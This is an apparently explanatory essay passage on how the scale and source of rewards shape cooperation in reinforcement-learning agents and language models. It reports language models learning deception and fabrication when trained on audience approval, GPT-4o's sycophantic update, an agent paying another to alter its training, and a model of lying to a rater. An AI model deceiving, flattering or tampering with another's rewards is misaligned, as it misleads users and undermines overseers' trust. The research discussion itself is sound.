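### Short training runs and penalties for change

In REINFORCE, the reward multiplies the step size, so making rewards ten times as large has the same effect as making steps ten times as large. For example, if the one-parameter agent from the prisoner's dilemma starts by cooperating half the time, defecting always earns 0.1 more, and the step size is 0.1, the agent cooperates about 44 per cent of the time after 100 average updates. With rewards ten times as large, it cooperates about 13 per cent of the time. Both rates would eventually approach zero, so the scale changes only how fast cooperation falls. Adam, an optimizer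 common in language-model training, removes most of this effect by dividing each update by a measure of the recent gradients' size.

A penalty for change makes the scale matter even when training runs to completion. For a single decision, the training objective is then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; b\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $b$ is the strength of the penalty, though earlier it stood for the baseline. The second sum, called the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different.

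At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the objective. This means that $r(a) - b\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ must be the same for every action, which gives

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}.$$

The table shows the results of this formula with $b=1$ for a model that initially defects 50 per cent of the time and for one that initially defects 10 per cent of the time.

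| Extra reward for defecting | Final defection, starting from 50% | Final defection, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small reward leaves most of the model's original disposition in place, while a large one overrides it. Since the formula depends only on $r/b$, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten.

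These figures assume a single decision and a partner whose behaviour stays fixed. When two agents train together, each changes what the other can gain by defecting. In the 5-3-1-0 game, defecting earns $1+q$ more than cooperating, where $q$ is the partner's cooperation rate. If both agents start at 50 per cent and $b=1$, neither would change further once both cooperate about 23 per cent of the time. That rate is about 46 per cent with payoffs a tenth as large, and below 0.01 per cent with payoffs ten times as large. In a repeated game, the calculation would also have to include the partner's later retaliation.

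*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a more general result about policies of this exponential kind. At a fixed strength of preference for better actions, only two kinds of change to the reward are guaranteed to leave such a policy unchanged. One adds terms whose total is the same whatever the agent does, and the other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Multiplying the reward is not one of them, so scale invariance, which holds for an agent that always takes the best action, does not hold for one that only takes better actions more often.

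### Normalized rewards

GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards before the update. Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Video-ToC*, had to work around this when they trained a model to answer questions about videos. They wanted to pay more for correct answers to questions that required more reasoning, so they set the reward for a correct answer, $\gamma$, between 0.37 and 1 depending on the question. A wrong answer earned 0. If $x$ out of $G$ attempts at a question are correct, each correct attempt has the advantage

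$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(G-x)}{G\,x}}.$$

The reward $\gamma$ has cancelled out. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.62 and each failure −0.54, whether success pays 1 point or 10. The advantage does depend on how rare success is. If six of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of only 0.54. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by $G-1$; dividing by $G$ makes the advantages slightly larger.)

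Tan and colleagues fixed the problem by multiplying the advantages by $\gamma$ after normalizing them. A designer who wanted honesty to count ten times as much in a large business deal as in a small one would need a similar correction, because GRPO compares only attempts at the same scenario.

Normalizing also stops the size of the rewards from determining their weight relative to the KL penalty. Suppose the model cooperates in two attempts, earning 3 points in each, and defects in two others, earning 3.1. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by $G$, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if defecting had earned 30. Under the exponential formula, the policy would shift slightly towards defection in the first case and very strongly in the second, but GRPO gives both the same update. A trivial difference in reward can therefore have a strong effect if nothing else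 makes the rewards vary, though a difference of 0.1 has little effect if chance events in the game move the rewards by several points.

### The ratio between parts of a reward

Neither the theorem nor normalization makes it safe to change only one part of a reward. Suppose a bargaining agent earns a task reward of 10 for a greedy split and 8 for an even one, and the designer adds a bonus for even splits. The table shows the effect of different bonuses. The last two columns assume that the agent initially chooses each split half the time.

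| Fairness bonus | Total for greedy split | Total for even split | Best choice | Greedy splits with a KL penalty ($b=1$) | GRPO advantage of a greedy split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Greedy | 88% | +1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Greedy | 73% | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | Tie | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | Even | 27% | −1 |

A bonus of 1 is too small to change the best choice. Under GRPO it doesn't change the update either, because any group that contains only these two rewards has the same advantages with or without the bonus. A designer who raised the bonus gradually would see no improvement until it passed 2, when the update would reverse. With a KL penalty and no normalization, a bonus of 1 would reduce greedy splits from 88 to 73 per cent.

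A small bonus can also have too much influence. When every attempt earns the same task reward, only the bonus differs between attempts, and GRPO's normalization makes that difference count as much as a difference in task reward would. This could happen with An and Du's reward for moral vocabulary.

When a reward combines several parts, each part's influence depends on its scale as well as its weight. If a task reward runs from 0 to 1,000 and a fairness score from 0 to 1, weighting them equally leaves fairness with almost no influence.

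Increasing the payoffs can make a fairness term ineffective for the same reason. In the version of Tennant and colleagues' reward that combined the agent's own payoff with a moral penalty, betraying a cooperator earned the agent 1 point and a penalty of 3. If the payoffs were ten times as large, betrayal would earn 10 points and the same penalty of 3. McKee and colleagues' penalty for missing a target angle has the same weakness, because the angle does not change when all the payoffs grow together. The Fehr-Schmidt penalties grow with the payoffs, so they keep their relative weight. A designer who uses a fixed penalty can avoid this problem by first rescaling the payoffs to a standard range.

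### Payoffs of different sizes in a prompt

Changing the payoffs in a prompt is much cheaper than training models on different rewards. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) spent less than 160 dollars on *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, whose main results cover 10,000 games between pairs of agents. The prompt described the prisoner's dilemma as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimize. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other received 10.

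Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Five models played ten-round games against copies of themselves, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompt told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The researchers ran ten games for each of the four ordered pairings of these personas, in every combination of model, language and penalty factor.

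| Model | Cooperation at 0.01 | At 1 | At 1,000 | Lowest and highest across all ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 40% | 37% and 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 65% | 44% and 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 68% | 68% and 87% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 48% | 42% | 41% | 40% and 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 87% | 27% and 91% |

A scale-invariant model would show no difference across a row, but all five models changed by more than chance would explain. Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels at random, and for each model at most about 0.25 per cent of the shuffles produced a range as wide as the real one.

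GPT and Grok generally cooperated more at larger scales, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Averaging the five models hides much of these differences, because the average varies by only 15 percentage points across the scales, while individual models vary by 25 points on average.

Grok accounts for much of the overall effect of scale. Han and colleagues analysed the average cooperation rates for all 250 combinations of model, language and scale. Differences between models explained 45.4 per cent of the variance. A scale effect common to all the models explained 5.8 per cent, and scale effects specific to particular models explained another 17.9 per cent. Without Grok, the common effect fell to 0.9 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The other four models still responded to scale, but in no clear shared direction. A separate analysis of individual games found some overall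 association between scale and cooperation whichever model the researchers removed.

Grok's cooperation rate fell and rose repeatedly as the rewards grew. It cooperated 82 per cent of the time at a scale of 0.25, 63 per cent at 0.5, 81 per cent at 1, 88 per cent at 10, 65 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 1,000. An agent that cared more as the stakes rose would be unlikely to behave this way, so Grok may have responded more to the particular numbers in the prompt than to their size. Its first moves, made before there was any history of play, varied even more across scales than its later ones.

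The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. Grok's cooperation ranged from 14 to 100 per cent in English but from 39 to 77 per cent in Chinese. However, the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but instructed the model to maximize its reward, an error the researchers kept from the original templates. Differences between languages may therefore come from the wording of the prompts.

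Unequal outcomes did not become more or less common as the scale changed. In this game, the players' penalties differ only in rounds where one cooperates and the other defects. After adjusting for the scale itself, Han and colleagues found no association between scale and the gap between the two players' penalties.

### When "selfish" agents cooperate more

The persona instructions had a stranger effect. The table shows how many percentage points more a model cooperated when it was described as cooperative in the prompt than when it was described as selfish. A negative number means the "selfish" agents cooperated more.

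| Model | All penalties at most 1 | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when told this, Qwen and Grok still cooperated more, and the instruction had almost no effect on GPT. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the instruction as intended at every scale. Han and colleagues reported it separately because its provider had labelled it a preview.

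Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story is ambiguous for Qwen and Grok, because a "cooperative" suspect might cooperate with the police, which means betraying the other suspect.

Another possibility is that some models treated the penalties as rewards. If 10, 6, 2 and 0 are points to collect, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the option that Han and colleagues count as cooperation becomes the selfish one, and vice versa. A model that followed its persona perfectly would then appear to do the opposite. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study by much the same team, reports a possible example: Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximize its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the scale was 0.1. Han and colleagues checked that their software recorded payoffs correctly, but not whether the models understood the game. Asking each model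 which outcome was best for it, at every scale, would help to show whether it had misread the game or its willingness to cooperate had changed.

Han and colleagues list four other possible causes of the scale effects. The story and persona stay the same as the numbers grow, so their relative influence may change. Models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers, companies post-train their models differently, and models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. They note that raising the stakes usually has only a modest effect on people's behavior.

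In one small test of number format with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 percentage point. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost 10 points. An extra zero therefore does not explain the effect of scale for this model, though other features of the numbers might.

### A study that found no effect of scale

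In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had language models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 per cent, and asked it to maximize its points. Several models defected at low similarity and cooperated at high similarity. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 and by 10 made no qualitative difference to any of the five models tested.

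Their theory of the models' behaviour explains why. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and cooperating with a defector pays 0. If the other agent defects when this agent defects, but cooperates with probability $s$ when this agent cooperates, then cooperating has an expected payoff of $2s$ and defecting pays 1, so cooperation is better when $s$ exceeds 50 per cent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 changes the comparison to $6s$ against 3, which has the same threshold.

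Adding 3 points to a player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates changes the ratios between the payoffs, because mutual cooperation then gives each player 5 points while mutual defection still gives 1. The similarity threshold for cooperation falls to 20 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B began to cooperate at lower similarity. These models responded to the ratios and ignored the payoffs' common scale, as they should according to the theorem.

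The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Much of the change that Han and colleagues found occurred at scales of 1 or below, and Kundu and colleagues tested no scale below 1. In Han and colleagues' study, each model's results at scales of 1 and 10 differed by at most 7 percentage points, though some models' results differed by about 10 points at scales in between. Kundu and colleagues took only 10 samples for each decision, too few to detect differences of that size reliably.

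The studies also differed in whether the models reasoned before answering. In Han and colleagues' study, one model used about 80,000 output tokens for 40,000 decisions, or two per decision, so the models had no room to write out any reasoning. Kundu and colleagues asked for reasoning before each answer, and the models often calculated expected payoffs. A model that does this correctly reaches the same decision at every scale, whereas one that answers immediately may react to how the numbers look. Running Han and colleagues' prompts with and without written reasoning would be an easy way to test this. For now, Han and colleagues' results are a better guide to agents that answer immediately than to agents that reason first.

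### Testing the size of rewards in training

Neither study shows how the size of a reward affects training, because the payoffs were only text in a prompt. Training rewards don't have to appear in the prompt, so a developer could state penalties of 10,000 there and train on rewards of 0 and 1, or do the reverse.

A simulation in Han and colleagues' study illustrates how far the two effects can diverge. They modelled a population of 100 players, each using one of four fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat or always defecting. Players sometimes copied one another, and the probability of copying was

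$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\lambda\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the other player earned before scaling, $\lambda$ is the payoff scale and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. This has the same form as the exponential formula for a model that starts at 50 per cent, with $\beta\lambda$ in place of $1/b$. Larger payoffs therefore made selection stronger. The long-run share of players who always defected rose from 27 per cent at a scale of 0.01 to 61 per cent at 1 and almost 100 per cent at 100.

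The language models changed in the opposite direction. The share of their games that most resembled constant defection fell from 44 per cent at the smallest scale to 28 per cent at the largest. Payoffs determine which behaviour becomes more common both when a population copies strategies and when a network is trained, although the two processes differ. Payoffs did not determine this in the prompted games.

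Some training experiments have compared different rewards, but they cannot isolate the effect of scale because they also changed which behaviour earns the most. Hughes and colleagues tried different weights for inequity aversion, and Piche and colleagues compared agents trained on their own payoffs with agents trained on summed rewards.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prisoner's dilemma, with the same prompt, and multiply only the reward, for example by 0.1, 1 and 10. Training would have to continue until cooperation levelled off, to separate the final result from the speed of learning. With a fixed KL penalty and no normalization, the exponential formula predicts that larger rewards would leave less of the model's original cooperation. If GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, the three copies should end up the same, apart from chance. A second set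 of runs could keep the reward fixed and change the numbers in the prompt, to show how much of any difference comes from the prompt.

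## Approval and peer rewards as social reinforcement

The rewards described so far mostly came from game programs, but people and other agents can also supply them. The training algorithm receives all of these rewards as numbers, so if an agent splits some coins evenly, a rating of 3 from an onlooker produces the same update as 3 points from the game program.

Material reinforcement ties reward to resources, points or task results, while social reinforcement ties it to approval, ratings or sanctions from people or other agents. The two can differ in who gives the reward, what it depends on, and whether the agent can influence the giver. For example, a game program rewards actual results, but a rater relies on their beliefs about those results, and the agent may be able to change those beliefs.

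Suppose an agent can take either 5 or 8 of 10 coins. Its reward is the number of coins it keeps, plus $w$ points if a rater believes that the split was even. If the rater catches a lie with probability $d$, the agent can expect

$$\text{even split: } 5+w \qquad \text{open greed: } 8 \qquad \text{greed with a lie: } 8+w(1-d).$$

With $w=10$, the even split earns 15 and open greed earns 8. But lying earns more than the even split unless the rater catches more than 30 per cent of lies. Approval discourages greed the rater can see, but its effect on hidden greed depends on how often the rater catches lies.

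### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the choices of audiences that could not check what they read. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred.

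El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience chose and discarded the other. This amounts to a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for the chosen message, 0 for the other and no baseline. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 per cent. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misleading about the product (for sales) or as disinformation (for the other two tasks).

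| Task and model | Gain in wins, percentage points | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but most rates stayed low. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, with almost no gain in sales. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more often and contained less disinformation.

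The paper's abstract makes the findings seem more dramatic, partly because two of its three comparisons mix results from different models or methods. For example, it pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama trained only on winning pitches. Misleading pitches from that model rose by 5.7 per cent, while the 14.0 per cent rise comes from Llama trained with text feedback.

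El and Zou also tried an audience described by demographic facts, such as age and income, instead of biographies. The trained models again won more often. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased on average with both audiences. With the demographic audience, however, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that training on approval increases exaggeration is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases disinformation.

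The set-up helps to explain the false claims. The audience saw the two messages but not the product description or news article behind them, so a made-up detail could win votes at no risk. Despite instructions to stay truthful, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description did not mention the material, and another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

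Some of the gain carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. But these participants were choosing between descriptions, and none received a product that didn't match its description. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

The main comparison is also with untrained models rather than with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages. Fine-tuning a model on its own output might increase false claims even if no audience chose between the messages, and a random-choice control would show how much of the increase the audience caused.

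Models can also learn to deceive without social rewards. Piche and colleagues rewarded a small model only with coins, and it learned to misstate the rules of a game to its opponent. In both experiments, the reward depended on a decision by someone the model could mislead.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

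In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but it did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

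Adding a new reward signal can change which answer earns the most, even if the old signal stays in place. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while users give them 0 and 2. If the user ratings have weight $v$, the frank answer earns 3 in total and the flattering one earns $2+2v$, so the flattering answer earns more when $v$ exceeds 0.5.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The new model also appeared popular in a small user trial. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so it was a poor check on a model that had just been trained to earn thumbs-ups. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response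 and released the model.

The timing of feedback also mattered. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user rates an answer soon after reading it, usually before finding out whether the advice was any good.

### Siding with the user against an absent person

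When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, only the user can rate the answer. A reward based on that rating counts the user's satisfaction and ignores the friend's, much as a summed reward ignores anyone outside the sum. The friend might also be best placed to point out that the user's story is incomplete.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on how sycophantic advice about a conflict affects the user. Participants who used a sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who used a non-sycophantic one. They also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

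In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Its answers may have kept users focused on their own grievances and so made them less willing to make amends, but the analysis cannot establish this cause.

These experiments measured how sycophantic models affect people and did not train any model on the participants' ratings. But participants gave higher ratings to the answers that did more harm to the relationship, so training on those ratings would push a model toward such answers.

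The work on audiences and users measures honesty and partiality, but not how a model divides resources. A model could flatter its user and still split coins evenly with a stranger. A closer test would have two people separately ask the model how to divide an inheritance or a bill they share, then check whether it recommends the same division to both, as an impartial model would.

### Gifts between agents

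Agents can also reward each other. The agents in Harvest already did something similar when they fined those who took too many apples. Gifting is the positive counterpart, in which an agent gives away part of its own reward. Lupu and Precup introduced the method in 2020, and Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied a version that leaves the group's total unchanged. If agent $i$ gives away $g_i$, the gifts change its reward by

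$$\sigma_i = -g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} g_j.$$

In a one-round game, an agent always does better by giving nothing ($g_i = 0$), because the gifts it receives do not depend on the gift it makes. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues therefore proved that adding gifts to such a game creates no new stable outcomes in which agents play fixed moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents still defect and give nothing.

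Gifts can help in games that already have a good stable outcome which is hard to reach. In a two-player stag hunt, both players earn 2 if they hunt together, and a player who forages earns 1 whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone gets $r$, a negative number. If the partner hunts with probability $p$, hunting is better when

$$2p+(1-p)\,r > 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

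With $r=-6$, hunting earns more on average than foraging only if the partner hunts more than 87.5 per cent of the time. Agents that start with random moves hunt far less often than this, so they usually learn to forage. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues found that agents that could give each other rewards were more likely to end up hunting together. The agents gave rewards early in training and stopped later.

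Wang, Beliaev and colleagues attribute this to gifts making hunting less risky. But in the one-round game, an agent chooses its gift without seeing what the partner does. On average, the gift therefore adds the same amount to the partner's reward for hunting as for foraging, so it doesn't strengthen the incentive to hunt. The benefit must come from how the extra actions change the course of learning.

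### Learning to pay for cooperation

A peer reward creates an incentive when it depends on what the recipient does. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at discovering such rewards. Giving a reward lowers the giver's own return immediately, but the giver benefits only after the recipient has learned from many rewards, usually over several games. An algorithm that credits an action only with what follows in the same game will miss that benefit.

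The paper's algorithm, LIO, accounts for effects that continue after the game ends. Each agent has a policy that chooses its moves and a separate network, the incentive function, that sets the reward it gives each other agent based on their moves. Training repeats four steps.

1. The agents play a game. Agent $j$'s reward is its own payoff plus the payments it receives:

$$r^j = r^{j,\text{env}} + \sum_{i\neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}$$

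Here $\eta^i$ stands for the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function.

2. Each agent updates its policy on this total reward with an ordinary policy gradient. Its parameters change from $\theta^j$ to $\hat\theta^j$.

3. The agents play again with their new policies.

4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own payoff in the second game, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first.

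The fourth step uses the chain rule. Leaving out the charge, the gradient for agent $i$'s incentive function is

$$\nabla_{\eta^i}J^i = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta^j}J^i,$$

where $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff in the second game. The first factor measures how a change in the payments would have changed what agent $j$ learned. The second measures how a change in agent $j$'s behaviour affects agent $i$'s payoff. Like LOLA, LIO shapes what a partner learns, but it does so through payments instead of moves in the game.

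The prisoner's dilemma in this study pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for exploiting and −3 for being exploited. Defecting always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, while a partner's cooperation is always worth 2 points. If agent 1 pays $\eta_C$ when agent 2 cooperates and $\eta_D$ when it defects, the change in agent 2's probability of cooperating is proportional to

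$$\eta_C-\eta_D-1.$$

Without rewards from agent 1, this is −1, and agent 2 learns to defect. If agent 1 gives 1.5 for cooperation and nothing for defection, it is +0.5, and agent 2 learns to cooperate. Agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 points to agent 1 whatever agent 1 does, so the fourth step always raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$. When both agents use LIO, each learns to reward the other enough that it cooperates. Yang and colleagues proved this for exact updates, and in 20 training runs with sampled updates, pairs of LIO agents finished close to full cooperation.

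They also tested LIO in the Escape Room, a game in which an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door that opens only while another agent pulls a lever. The agent pulling the lever loses 1 point and gains nothing directly. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals because they either waited at the start or both headed for the door. Giving ordinary learners an action that rewards the other agent worked in some runs and failed in others, as one would expect if the benefit of rewarding others appears only in later games.

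In a two-agent version of Cleanup, LIO came close to the total achieved by a central controller trained on both agents' payoffs, and did much better than inequity aversion. One agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. If only apples are counted, equality would be close to 0.5, the lowest possible score for two agents. The cleaner is much better off when the rewards it received are also counted.

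Giving rewards in Cleanup required little sacrifice, though, because an agent lost only 0.0001 points for each point it gave. Yang and colleagues found the size of this penalty hard to set. A large penalty drives the rewards to zero before either agent has learned their effects, while having no penalty may lead to wasteful rewards. The incentive function could also become less accurate. Late in training, the apple collector began to reward a test agent for firing its cleaning beam and missing the waste, perhaps because its real partner no longer missed and distinguishing hits from misses no longer mattered.

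### How the payer can exploit the recipient

Two LIO agents cooperate because each rewards the other for cooperating. Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, which could receive these rewards but not give them. The ordinary learner came to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, and their total payoff settled near −3.

The table shows how this works with an illustrative payment of 1.1, just above the amount needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

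| Outcome | Payer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect, no payment | −2 | −2 |
| Both cooperate, no payment | −1 | −1 |
| Payer defects, recipient cooperates: payoffs in the game | 0 | −3 |
| The same, if the payer bears the full cost of the payment | −1.1 | −1.9 |

The recipient's reward is −1.9, slightly better than the −2 of mutual defection, so its training reinforces the arrangement even though its payoff in the game is −3, the worst available. The agent giving the reward gets the best payoff in the game and has no reason to cooperate, because no other agent rewards it for doing so.

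In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, giving reward to the other player did not reduce the giver's own payoff, which stayed at 0. Deducting the gift from that payoff would shrink the giver's advantage but not remove its reason to defect, since defecting would still earn it 1 point more than cooperating. Compared with mutual defection, the giver would gain 0.9 and the recipient only 0.1.

How much the recipient has lost depends on what the payments are worth outside training. If they are money, −1.9 fairly describes its position, and the deal is merely bad. If they are only numbers that enter its update, the payer has altered the recipient's training, and whoever deployed the recipient is left with −3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this danger and connect it with reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces a reward. Although their recipients cannot refuse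 a payment, the researchers suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept some incentives and reject others, depending on how the payer behaves.

### Rewards for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. The reward of agent $k$ is

$$r^k=\alpha e^k+\beta\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\text{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j\mid s^j)\right].$$

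The first term is the agent's own payoff $e^k$ multiplied by a weight. The second term uses the KL divergence to compare two predictions of agent $j$'s next move. One prediction takes into account the move agent $k$ actually made, and the other averages over all the moves agent $k$ could have made.

Suppose agent $k$ is equally likely to go left or right. If it goes left, agent $j$ follows with probability 0.9, and if it goes right, with probability 0.1. On average agent $j$ follows half the time, so going left earns an influence reward of

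$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37.$$

The calculation would be the same if agent $j$ were running away. The formula measures how much another agent's behaviour changed, not whether the change benefited that agent. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to gain influence in uncooperative ways.

Even so, influence rewards increased the total payoff in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one run of Cleanup, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple. This gave it influence over the other agents, because they could tell from its movements whether there were apples they could not see, and they adjusted their plans accordingly.

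The researchers then gave the agents a separate message channel and used the influence reward to train the part of each network that chose the messages. Listeners learned their moves from their own payoffs alone, so they had no reason to act on a useless message. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests the messages helped, although the correlation could also arise if better players were better at using messages. Jaques and colleagues add that listeners would start ignoring a speaker that lies repeatedly, but this safeguard may not hold between agents that meet only once.

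This arrangement differs from the two that went wrong in the listener's position. Here the listener lost out by acting on a bad message and could ignore the next one. El and Zou's simulated buyers lost nothing when a pitch was false, and Yang and colleagues' recipient could not refuse a payment.

An influence reward also needs less information than most fairness rewards. In the final version, each agent learned to predict the others' moves from what it saw, without access to their payoffs. But total payoff was the main measure of success, so the results do not show that the agents shared the apples evenly.

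### Reputation and gossip

With a reputation, an agent that helps one partner can receive its reward from another. Researchers often study this with the donation game, in which a donor pays a cost $c$ to give a recipient a larger benefit $b$. Suppose an agent is a donor in this round and a recipient in the next, and others help only those who have recently helped someone. Helping then costs $c$ now and brings $b$ later, so it is worthwhile when

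$$\gamma b > c,$$

where $\gamma$ is again the value of the next round relative to the current one. If $b=3$ and $c=1$, then $\gamma$ must exceed 1/3. The agent's reward can remain its own payoff, since reputation changes what other agents do and thereby changes which action has the higher payoff.

The calculation assumes that the others already pay attention to reputation. Agents that learn from scratch have to discover both that a good reputation is worth having and that they should treat partners according to their reputations, and neither is useful without the other. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a reputation mechanism alone was not enough to lead agents to cooperate, but that they did cooperate when it was combined with an intrinsic reward.

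In more recent methods, agents learn how to judge one another. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents on a grid learned to assign reputations to their neighbours. Cooperators at first earned less than defectors, but as the agents learned to assign suitable reputations, cooperation came to earn more and clusters of cooperators formed. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained both the rules for judging others and the policies that use those judgements entirely on rewards from the environment. When their agents played copies of themselves, shared standards of reputation and cooperation emerged together. However, self-play cannot show whether agents trained with different methods would judge the same act differently, as they might.

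Language models can pass on reputations in words. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes a system in which, after an encounter, each model considers whether it is satisfied with the other's behaviour, decides whether to gossip about it, and picks a listener. The developers wrote this procedure into the prompts, so the models did not have to learn it through training.

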